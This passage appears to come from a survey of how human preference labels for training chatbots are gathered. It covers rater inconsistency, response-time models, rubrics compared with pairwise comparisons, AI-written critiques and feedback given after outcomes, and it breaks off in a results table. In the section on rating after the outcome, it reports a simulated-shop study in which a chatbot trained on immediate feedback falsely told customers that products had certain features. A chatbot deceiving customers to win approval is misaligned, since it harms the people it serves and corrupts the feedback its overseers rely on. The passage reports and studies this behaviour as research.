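Keeping the range of scores did not help by itself. Using mean scores, both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. The benefit came from the caution, which penalises any answer that divides raters. This is useful when disagreement signals danger, but it could also count against information that a minority badly needs, such as advice about the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these scores, so the figures describe only what the reward models preferred.

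Later work has refined the idea. In the version with μ and σ, choices alone do not determine the two values. For example, doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the predicted choices the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by using coarse labels of answer quality to determine the values. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that raters' disagreement often forms clusters or opposite poles, which a normal curve cannot represent because it has a single peak. Its reward model can produce several peaks, and does so more often for answers on which people disagreed more.

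Other methods learn a separate reward for each rater or type of rater. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes one that gives each person or group a position in a shared space of preferences. The survey also cites a result that, under some conditions, the best single chatbot for several types of people is the one that maximises the average reward over the types. Finding it may require knowing which rater or type gave each label, and many datasets lack this information.

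*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that most of this research stops at the reward model. An exception is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which tested how a trained model's behaviour depends on the raters' demographic group, the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method. It did not test rating time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites this study as evidence that the four factors it tested can all change what a model learns to do. *Hidden Consensus* adds that collecting diverse opinions achieves little if training then reduces several acceptable answers to a single target.

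### Raters who contradict themselves

A reward model for each rater makes sense only if raters have settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not reflect such preferences, particularly on questions of value. They draw on sixty years of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on. They also note that raters' preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better than the other.

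They propose four tests for unstable judgements:

- The rater scores the same item again at a later date.
- The rater scores two items that mean the same but differ in wording.
- The rater sees the same answers in a different order.
- The rater judges several items that involve the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the repeat and wording tests to existing data. They looked for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 136 among 683 pairs (20 per cent) in PRISM and 240 among 673 (36 per cent) in PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is.

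The researchers then examined 44 conflicts in PRISM where the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They attributed 25 to raters who had no real preference. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In 14 cases, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. One rater was shown a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model and scored it 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. They attributed four conflicts to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view.

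This breakdown depends on how the researchers read each case. It also covers only conflicts, so it does not show that 57 per cent of all ratings lack an underlying preference. Some conflicts may have a simpler cause, because PRISM participants rated their opening answers side by side, and the same greeting could get a different score depending on the answers shown with it.

For the wording test, the researchers used seven pairs of prompts from PluriHarms, three of which they considered equivalent. On those three, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to raise its power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers attribute this difference to surface wording. But a rater who knows little about reactors might not realise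 that the requests are equally dangerous, and would then score them differently through lack of knowledge rather than inconsistency.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

In the paper's results, the 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the abstract describes them as the effect of removing the less consistent half. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, removing that half would raise the overall mean by only half the gap, about 6.6 points. The 18.6 per cent is the share of verdicts that changed, and the data contain no independent standard of harm to show whether those changes were improvements.

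### Whether filtering removes legitimate minorities

In the example of the polished answer, the kind of filter determines which group of raters loses more members. Suppose raters see the same pair twice and choose independently each time. A quick rater repeats their choice with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, and a checker with probability 0.1² + 0.9², or 82 per cent. A filter for self-contradiction therefore removes more of the quick raters. A filter for disagreement with the majority removes more of the checkers, because the majority favours the polished answer, which quick raters choose 70 per cent of the time and checkers only 10 per cent.

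The tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose are less likely to exclude minorities than the common practice of discarding labels that most raters dispute, because someone with an unusual but settled view will pass them. The researchers found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in raters' consistency, although they could not rule out small effects.

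In PluriHarms, however, filtering would remove more lenient raters than strict ones, and some of the lenient raters may hold a reasonable minority view. The scale could also make them look inconsistent, because a rater who uses the middle of it has more room to give scores that conflict by 15 points than a strict rater who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100. This could account for part of the link between strictness and consistency. A developer could check by comparing the raters on repeated yes-or-no judgements.

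Filters for self-contradiction also miss consistent errors. For example, a rater may always take "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot detect such differences in interpretation, and suggest using interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find them. They leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

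*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the effect of keeping only the majority's label, using a small language model called BERT and HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts. Training on majority labels made the model overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, where raters had disagreed. The paper extends this to reward models only as a hypothesis. It also warns that a two-to-one split may just mean that one rater misread the post. A developer therefore cannot tell from disagreement alone whether the dissenting rater holds a minority view or made a mistake. A second judgement from the same person, with a written reason, would help.

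### The rater's state as a hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could bias many raters' judgements in the same direction. They propose that long exposure to stressful material may shift what raters reward, for example towards answers that offer immediate and intense emotional validation, but they have not shown that this happens.

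Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If s is the rater's state, each state has its own probability that A beats B, and the reward model learns from the average over states:

recorded probability = average over s of P(A preferred to B in state s)

Suppose rested raters choose a comforting answer over a more accurate one 45 per cent of the time, and strained raters 65 per cent of the time. If strained raters supply 30 per cent of the labels, the comforting answer wins 51 per cent of comparisons. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias as long as the share of strained raters stayed the same.

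Shared conditions could also make raters' errors similar, so that extra labels add less information than independent ones would. If any two labels have a correlation of ρ, then n labels are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 1,000 labels are worth about 91.

The evidence for the starting assumption is indirect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and less from ranking chatbot answers. The same workers may move between these tasks and could carry strain from one to another. Preference datasets often include the time of each label but seldom the rater's workload, breaks or earlier assignments.

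The paper offers five testable predictions, minimum effect sizes for a first audit, and a plan for a pilot study on publicly available models. It does not claim to identify how any particular chatbot was trained. Even if an audit found the predicted style in a chatbot's answers, the style might come from something other than quick ratings, such as the answers used in supervised fine-tuning. To test the cause, researchers would have to vary the raters' working conditions and have the same raters judge comparable pairs of answers under each condition.

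### How choice time can reveal the strength of a preference

A vote shows which answer a rater preferred but not by how much. Choice time, which an interface can easily record, might indicate the strength of the preference. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which treats a choice as a gradual accumulation of evidence. As the rater compares two answers, the accumulated evidence shifts a little towards A or B at each moment, with some random variation. The rater chooses A when the evidence reaches a boundary at +a, and B when it reaches −a.

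The average speed at which the balance moves is called the drift, v. It represents how strongly the rater prefers A, and is negative if they prefer B. The boundary represents caution, since a rater with a larger a waits for more evidence. If the random variation has unit size, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 2av. Now count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The model gives

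average signed choice = tanh(av)

average choice time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Dividing the average choice by the average time cancels the tanh and leaves v/a. For a rater whose caution stays the same, this ratio is proportional to the strength of the preference.

The table shows some values for a boundary of 1, with time in arbitrary units.

| Choices for the preferred answer | Drift | Average choice time |
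|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 2.30 | 0.43 |

Response time is of little use for measuring weak preferences, because a 60–40 choice takes almost as long as a 50–50 one, but it helps more with strong preferences. Between the last two rows, the share of choices rises by only 9 points, while the time falls by about 40 per cent. Estimating a preference of 99 per cent from votes alone would take hundreds of repetitions.

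### Training methods that use choice time

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the ratio to train a reward model. When *a* is set to 1, the average signed choice *Y* equals the score difference *r* times the average time, so one could choose *r* to minimise the average of (*Y* − *r* × *t*)², where *t* is an estimate of the average time for that pair of answers. But if *t* is 10 per cent too high, *r* comes out 9 per cent too low.

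Their method adds a correction based on the observed time T and a rough first estimate of the score difference, r₀:

loss = average of (Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

An error in t now affects two terms, and the effects largely cancel. If t and r₀ are both 10 per cent too high, the error in r is only about 0.9 per cent. The researchers tested the method on pairs of computer-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model. Training with the new loss gave more accurate scores than training on choices alone. This shows that the method works when people behave as the model assumes, but the test did not check whether they do. The method also assumes that all raters share the same preferences once the reward model has the right inputs.

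When raters differ, the simple ratio of the pooled vote to the average choice time can have the opposite sign from the average drift. Choice times are positive, so dividing by their average never changes which answer is ahead. In the example of the polished answer, if every rater has a boundary of 1, the ratio is 0.04 / 0.88, or about +0.05, even though the average drift is −0.03.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each choice by its own time before averaging:

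estimated average drift = average of z × w(t)

Here z is +1 or −1, t is the time one rater took, and w is a function that depends on the boundary. For very quick choices, w is close to a/t − 1/a, and for very slow ones it approaches zero. The researchers prove that, if the boundary is known, this estimate is unbiased for any mix of preferences among raters. It works even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice, in which case votes alone are not enough to find the average.

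The boundary is unknown in practice, so the method estimates it from the distribution of response times. It averages exp(−λt) for a large λ, which gives most of the weight to the fastest choices, and a few accidental clicks could distort the estimate.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared its estimates with the average of the participants' individual preferences, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method scored about 0.998 and a Bradley-Terry model scored 0.993 to 0.994. Both scores were close to 1, and choosing between two sums of money is much simpler than judging a page of text.

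Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use choice time to predict the preferences of people who were not in the training data. Their model receives a few of a new person's choices as examples and predicts the next one. They tested it on 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food at random from the pair they chose. Including choice times raised accuracy on new people from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent with 16 examples, but only from 58.1 to 60.5 per cent with four. Sun and colleagues did not use chatbot ratings either, and they acknowledge that reliable times may be hard to collect in practice.

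### The weak result on chatbot answers

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested choice time on ratings of chatbot answers. Because people may work at different speeds, their method compares times only within a group of similar judgements, such as those by the same rater, and uses the order of the times instead of their length in seconds. If someone made three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the reward model learns to give the first pair of answers the largest score difference and the last pair the smallest.

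The method treats this order like a race. If s is the score difference in favour of the chosen answer, the probability that a given comparison ranks first is

exp(s) / (sum of exp(s) over all comparisons in the group + 1)

The formula then repeats for the comparisons that remain. The extra 1 stands for a score difference of zero, which is always ranked last, so the model also learns to score the chosen answer higher than the other. With only one comparison in the group, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

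In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, the method matched an ordinary reward model with 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and each pair was judged four times. In this dataset, choice time was not a useful sign of how strong a preference was.

The researchers suggest this is because MultiPref raters also had to say how strong their preference was, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justify their choice. The recorded time includes all this work, so it may reveal little about the choice itself. A simpler rating page might give better results, but the researchers had no data from one to test this.

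The ranking method did work when the researchers ranked pairs by how far the four raters agreed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points, and the method needed about 30 per cent fewer pairs to match the ordinary model on that test. Ranking pairs by how strong the raters said their preferences were added 0.6 points, which could be chance.

Agreement can be misleading, since four raters may agree only because the same heading impressed them all. The method also treats a split vote as a weak preference, even when the raters form two groups with strong and opposite views. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models.

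### Quick choices for the wrong reasons

All the time-based methods treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. But a rater may also choose quickly because an answer is obviously attractive, or because they want to finish.

In the drift-diffusion model, evidence is anything that moves the rater towards a choice, including a bold heading. The drift therefore measures how strong an impression an answer makes, not whether that impression is sound. As a result, a reward model trained on choice times could learn the raters' shortcuts more efficiently.

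The model can represent haste as a low boundary, but the ratio is then misleading. Suppose two raters have the same drift of 1.10. The careful one has a boundary of 1, picks the preferred answer 90 per cent of the time and averages 0.73 units of time. The hasty one has a boundary of 0.5, picks it 75 per cent of the time and averages 0.23 units. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives 1.10 for the careful rater and 2.20 for the hasty one, so the less reliable rater seems to have a preference twice as strong.

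Ranking each rater's response times separately removes constant differences in speed between raters, but not changes in one rater's caution, such as rushing through the last pairs of a shift. Echenique and colleagues' method assumes that all raters have the same boundary, which they list as a limitation.

The assumption of a common boundary matters most when some raters check the answers and others do not. Under this assumption, the checkers in the polished-answer example would decide faster than the quick raters because their preference is stronger. Real checkers would take longer because they have to look things up. Suppose the quick raters take 20 seconds on average and the checkers 120. The ratios are then +0.020 per second for the quick raters and −0.007 for the checkers, and the average over all raters is +0.012 in favour of the wrong answer. The method is meant to give full weight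 to the checkers' strong preference, but it would discount that preference because they took the time to check.

The theory covers only the time spent deciding, so one could subtract the time spent reading and checking. Sawarni and colleagues allow for such a delay and treat it as known in their main analysis, but they note that for text it may depend on what the rater is reading. It would also depend on whether the rater checks, and a single timestamp cannot separate reading from checking. An interface that recorded scrolling and opened links could partly separate them.

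Researchers could distinguish the explanations by having raters judge some pairs again, first under the same conditions and then with sources. A hasty choice should often change when the rater judges the pair again under the same conditions. A choice based on an answer's obvious appeal should stay the same in that first repeat but change once the rater has seen the sources, if the answer is wrong. A strong and well-founded preference should stay the same both times. None of the four studies of choice time ran such a test on chatbot answers.

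Until someone does, it is safer to use choice time to check whether a rater could have read the answers. At 240 words a minute, two answers of 200 words take about 100 seconds to read. A choice made after five seconds may be right, because a refusal or an answer in the wrong language is obvious at once. But it doesn't show that the rater compared the two answers in full, and a developer has no good reason to count it as an especially strong preference.

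## Slower and more structured ways of rating

Timing a rater shows at most whether they had enough time to read the answers. To get better judgements, a developer has to change the rating task so that raters are more likely to notice what they would miss on a first reading. The table lists nine ways to do this.

| Method | What the rater does | Error it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Works with a longer time limit, or none | Missing a mistake that takes minutes to find |
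| Separate marks | Scores accuracy and style separately | Letting good style raise the mark for accuracy |
| Rubric | Scores the answer against a written list of criteria | Overlooking omissions or applying personal standards |
| Sources | Looks up the answer's claims | Accepting a plausible falsehood |
| Expert raters | Judges answers in their own field | Missing a mistake through lack of knowledge |
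| Written reasons | Explains the choice | Choosing on a vague impression |
| Discussion | Agrees on a verdict with another rater | Missing a detail that someone else would notice |
| AI critiques | Reads an AI model's list of possible faults | Missing faults in long or difficult answers |
| Hindsight | Rates the answer after learning what it led to | Rewarding promises that turn out to be false |

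These methods overlap in practice, because a rater who looks up a claim also takes longer. Experiments rarely separate them.

### Time, expertise, reasons and discussion

More time helps only if the rater can use it to find the mistake. A rater can settle the clock question by spending a minute or two drawing a clock face, but raters can miss other mistakes even after a much longer search. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors for OpenAI reviewed code written by ChatGPT. They came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per example. AI models still caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted in the code than these reviewers did.

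The researchers thought the main reason was that the contractors wrote shorter reviews. They also found gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. A longer time limit would not make up for unfamiliarity with a library, and some tasks required more specific expertise than five years of general experience provided.

Having raters write down their reasoning discourages snap judgements and gives reviewers something concrete to examine when raters disagree, according to *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for AI agents that operate computers. For the test, six graduate students in computer science judged recordings of agents at work. Three of them independently chose a verdict on each recording and wrote down their reasoning, and more experienced researchers settled disagreements. The whole process took about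 800 hours.

A rater who writes down a reason did not necessarily choose for that reason. In the experiment on choice blindness, people justified answers they had rejected, and Wu found that these explanations were as long as genuine ones and took as much time to write. He also cites an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but they attributed their choice to differences in the stockings and never mentioned position.

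Wu suggests that raters state their criteria before they choose. A rater who first writes that the number must be right has a reason to check the answer to the clock puzzle, while one who explains the choice afterwards can just praise the bold heading. Wu did not test whether stating criteria first improves the labels.

Discussion should help most when one rater can point to something the other has overlooked. In *EditScore* (2025), two experts compared five edited versions of an image, discussed visible faults and had to agree on a ranking. Rankings from a single pair matched the majority vote of the whole expert pool more than 97 per cent of the time. A pair could therefore replace a larger group, but discussion would not remove a bias that the whole group shared. Faults in an image are also easier to point out than false claims in a text, which both raters may miss.

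### Separate marks and rubrics

Asking Wu and Aji's crowdworkers to rate accuracy separately did not make them check it, and a confident tone led Hosking and colleagues' raters to mark fewer factual errors. Psychologists call it a halo effect when an overall impression influences the marks for separate qualities. Research has also found halo effects in the marking of school and university essays with rubrics.

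Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics against plain comparisons in *JudgmentBench*. They recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience and used 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as answering the arguments in a brief or revising an indemnity clause. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to complete the tasks to an excellent, good or intermediate standard of depth, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgement and nuance.

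Each lawyer used only one method to complete a task. In the rubric condition, they scored one output from each level against criteria that legal experts had written for that task, with deductions for faults such as invented facts. In the comparison condition, they saw the three outputs in pairs and chose the better of each pair. The researchers collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

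| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality output chosen or scored higher | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The correlation is 1 if the three levels come out in the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places and −1 if the order is reversed. If four tasks in five had the right order and the rest had one such swap, the average would be about 0.9.

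Comparisons that were right only two-thirds of the time could produce such a good ranking because they were pooled. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons in each task. If each comparison is right 67 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time.

The rubrics did badly partly because two outputs of different quality received the same number of points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria. When the points differed, the better output usually received more. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' rankings. Different criteria might have done better, since the experts who wrote these had not designed them to measure the six qualities that the instructions varied.

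The test also gives little evidence of how well lawyers catch mistakes, because the researchers varied depth and precision but did not plant false statements. Outputs written to an excellent standard were also not always better than those written to a good standard. When GPT-5.4 compared such pairs, it preferred the excellent one only 69 per cent of the time, so the 66.9 per cent figure does not directly measure the lawyers' accuracy.

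### How much of the advantage was length

In the original comparisons, the higher-quality output was also the longer one 99.3 per cent of the time, so a lawyer who always picked the longer text would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with one output in each pair changed. They kept the excellent output and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, reversing the difference in length. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400. The lawyers chose the excellent output 70.3 per cent of the time in the original pairs but only 43.7 per cent of the time in the new ones.

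The researchers estimated the contribution of length with a simple model. Let L be the advantage that the excellent output gains from being longer, and Q its advantage from everything else:

original win rate = 50 + Q + L

win rate after the reversal = 50 + Q − L

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66 per cent of the original advantage of 20.3 points above chance. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 94 per cent.

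The model assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting an output changes only its length. Either assumption may be wrong. A longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, so raters may prefer it because it is better, and a weaker output stretched to more than twice its length may gain useful analysis as well as padding.

Which output was longer also affected the lawyers' choices more than how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, they chose the higher-quality output 64.0 per cent of the time when the two were closest in length and 65.7 per cent when they were furthest apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have saved some of the time by using length as a shortcut. They did not repeat the rubric ratings with the lengths reversed, so nobody knows whether comparisons would keep their advantage over rubrics if length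 did not indicate quality.

Rubrics keep one advantage in any case. A developer can see which criteria an answer failed, while a comparison records only the winner.

### AI critiques and false alarms

Another way to help raters is to show them a list of possible faults. In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Raters listed the faults they could find in summaries of stories and articles, with no time limit. Some raters also saw eight critiques by a language model and could accept, edit or ignore them.

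To measure how many real faults the raters missed, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw. Raters found the intended flaw 45 per cent of the time with the critiques and 27 per cent without them. They took slightly longer with the critiques, mainly because they wrote down more faults.

The summaries' writers judged 71 per cent of the faults that raters listed with help to be valid, compared with 73 per cent of those listed without it. Raters listed more faults with help, so the number of invalid ones rose even though the valid share barely changed. The averages imply that invalid faults rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

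Critiques also lowered the scores. Without them, raters found fault with 54 per cent of the model's own summaries and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With them, raters found fault with 78 per cent and gave an average of 4.9. A reward model trained on the assisted ratings would therefore learn from lower scores for the same kind of summary, but the researchers did not train one to test the effect.

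McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to write critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code so that each mistake's location was known, and tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases.

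CriticGPT raised more false alarms than people did, sometimes reporting bugs that didn't exist or flagging trivial problems. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include both real and imaginary ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those the contractors wrote alone. They had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's reviews, but still more than unaided human reviews.

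The critiques also exposed mistakes in existing training labels. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time. The 24 per cent figure seems to cover only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the critiques may not account for the whole difference.

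The researchers warn that a critic can introduce its own biases. If the same model advises every rater, its mistakes could bias them all in the same way, even if they would otherwise have made different errors.

### Evidence without a verdict

Raters can also rely on an assistant when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how to prevent this. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked online workers, who could search the web, whether each was accurate. They counted a verdict as correct if it matched a label from high-quality human raters.

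An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 per cent for the average worker. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence scores were lowest, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time. People did better than the AI on these, so the researchers used these sentences to study which kinds of help made people more accurate.

Workers without help were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Those who saw search results and quotations selected by the AI were right 73.3 per cent of the time, a small but statistically significant gain. None of the other kinds of help, such as the AI's reasoning, verdicts or confidence, produced a significant improvement.

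When the AI fact-checker was right, workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts scored 86 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for workers without help. When it was wrong, the same display made workers significantly less accurate than those without help, which cancelled out the gain. Workers who saw only search results and quotations scored 79.3 per cent when the AI was right and 64.0 per cent when it was wrong, the latter no worse than the 61.5 per cent that workers scored without help. Workers who saw only this evidence still had to decide for themselves, because they had no explained verdict to copy.

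Jain and colleagues also tried showing workers one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This avoided over-reliance but did not make workers more accurate. Some workers may have ignored both arguments.

In a later round, when the workers had more practice, those without help were right 82.7 per cent of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1 per cent. Showing workers search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence now reduced it.

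The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to practice, but the workers may also have taken more time. They made about 25 judgements an hour in the first round and an average of 13 in the later experiments. The second figure includes workers with AI help, so it does not show exactly how much the unaided workers slowed down.

### Rating after the outcome

A rater who knows what an answer led to may not need to study the answer itself. *RLHS* applies this idea in a simulated shop, where a chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely told customers that products had certain features.

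Liang and colleagues explain the problem as one of prediction. A customer who rates a conversation straight away has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Suppose that a suitable television would have a value of 0.75 to the customer and an unsuitable one a value of −1, and that 30 per cent of televisions like this one are suitable. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 95 per cent, then

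value the customer expects = 0.95 × 0.75 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.66

value on average = 0.30 × 0.75 − 0.70 × 1 = −0.48

Better salesmanship can make a customer expect more from an unsuitable television, but it cannot make the television suit them, so feedback given after the outcome removes the reward for false assurances.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical, so the researchers had a language model simulate what the customer would do and whether the product would meet their needs. Even if the simulation makes errors, they do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by distorting the customer's expectations.

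The table shows the results of an online study in which 200 participants used the finished chatbots. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after they learned whether the product met their requirement. Value is measured the same way as in the earlier training.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
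| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so thumbs ratings collected then could not have distinguished them. The differences appeared when people learned what they had bought. Further simulations with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

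Outcomes in the shop were unusually easy to simulate because a table listed every product's features, but no such table exists for advice about a quarrel or a career. A developer would have to predict the outcome of that advice, and if the predictions always favoured one kind of advice, the labels would favour it too.

### What an hour of rating buys

At the median times in *JudgmentBench*, a rater can compare about 31 pairs of answers in an hour or rate about 13 single answers with a rubric. Twelve rubric ratings would score three answers on each of four tasks, which gives scores for 12 pairs of answers.

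Yang and colleagues value the law-firm lawyers' time at 1,000 dollars an hour, so a comparison costs about 32 dollars and a rubric rating about 79. The lawyers recruited through a data company cost 125 dollars an hour, or about 4 dollars per comparison and 10 per rubric rating. These figures are based on median times, so they understate the full cost, because some judgements took much longer. The average time per judgement across both methods was about 4.8 minutes, even after the researchers excluded times above half an hour.

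In this experiment, the cheaper method also recovered the intended order better, so a developer with the same aim would have no reason to pay for these rubrics. *Baby Bear* (2024) tested another cheap method, in which people rate items by moving a slider. The results closely matched rankings from a costlier method in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst of a small set.

The choice is harder when the slower method is more accurate. If each label is right with probability p, the number of labels needed to identify the better answer with a given level of confidence is roughly proportional to

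p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

The numerator measures how much the votes vary, and the denominator how far they lean towards the right answer. By this formula, 31 quick labels, each right 60 per cent of the time, are worth about as much as 13 careful labels, each right 65 per cent of the time. A careful method that reaches only 62 per cent is not worth the extra time.

The formula applies when p is above one half and raters err independently. The next table shows what happens when a shared bias pushes p below one half for the quick labels. We assume all the labels concern the same pair of answers, and we count a tie as half right.

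| Type of label | Chance that a label is right | Majority right after 1 hour | Majority right after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, random errors (31 an hour) | 60% | 87% | over 99% |
| Careful, random errors (13 an hour) | 62% | 81% | over 99% |
| Quick, shared bias (31 an hour) | 45% | 29% | 4% |
| Careful, bias mostly removed (13 an hour) | 55% | 64% | 87% |

When raters' errors are random, having more labels is more useful than having slightly more accurate ones. But if a shared bias leads most quick raters to the wrong answer, a smaller number of careful labels is much more useful, even though each careful rater is right only 55 per cent of the time.

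Real raters fall between these cases. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' experiment, individual workers were right 75.1 per cent of the time. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority was right 80.6 per cent of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The workers evidently tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, so extra ratings helped less.

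*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) varied the quality and number of labels separately in simulations. Bradley-Terry reward models did better than an alternative that treats the task as classification when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, but the alternative lost less accuracy as errors became more common. A developer can therefore offset some labelling errors by changing how the reward model learns. However, the simulated raters made random errors, mostly on close pairs, and did not share a preference for answers that are appealing but wrong.

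The value of extra labels also depends on how many the developer already has. Switching all raters from the slower *JudgmentBench* method to the faster one would give a developer 24,600 comparisons instead of 10,000. Under Aouad and colleagues' square-root rule, that increase would raise the best possible improvement by only about 5 per cent. A developer with few labels gains more from speed, especially if the extra labels cover new questions, while one that already has many may gain more from removing a bias.

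Another approach uses careful human ratings only where they are most useful. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and used the majority vote of human workers for the other 280 sentences, about 15 per cent of the total. This combination was right 89.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. When the workers had search results and quotations to help them, it was right 91.3 per cent of the time. The approach depends on the AI rarely being wrong when it is confident, since no person checks those verdicts.

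### Training a chatbot on each kind of label

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues tested whether better human labels lead to a better chatbot. Raters read pairs of long answers based on a supplied document, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. The chatbot that had written the answers then revised the disliked passages one at a time, producing a chain of improved versions.

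The full procedure took an average of 455 seconds per pair, 9 per cent longer than the 419 seconds for simply choosing between the answers. Raters had to read two long texts either way, so marking passages added little work.

The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the raters' choices between two original answers, and trained other copies to prefer revised answers to earlier versions. Four people then compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts. The table gives the results as Elo ratings.

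| Training material | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
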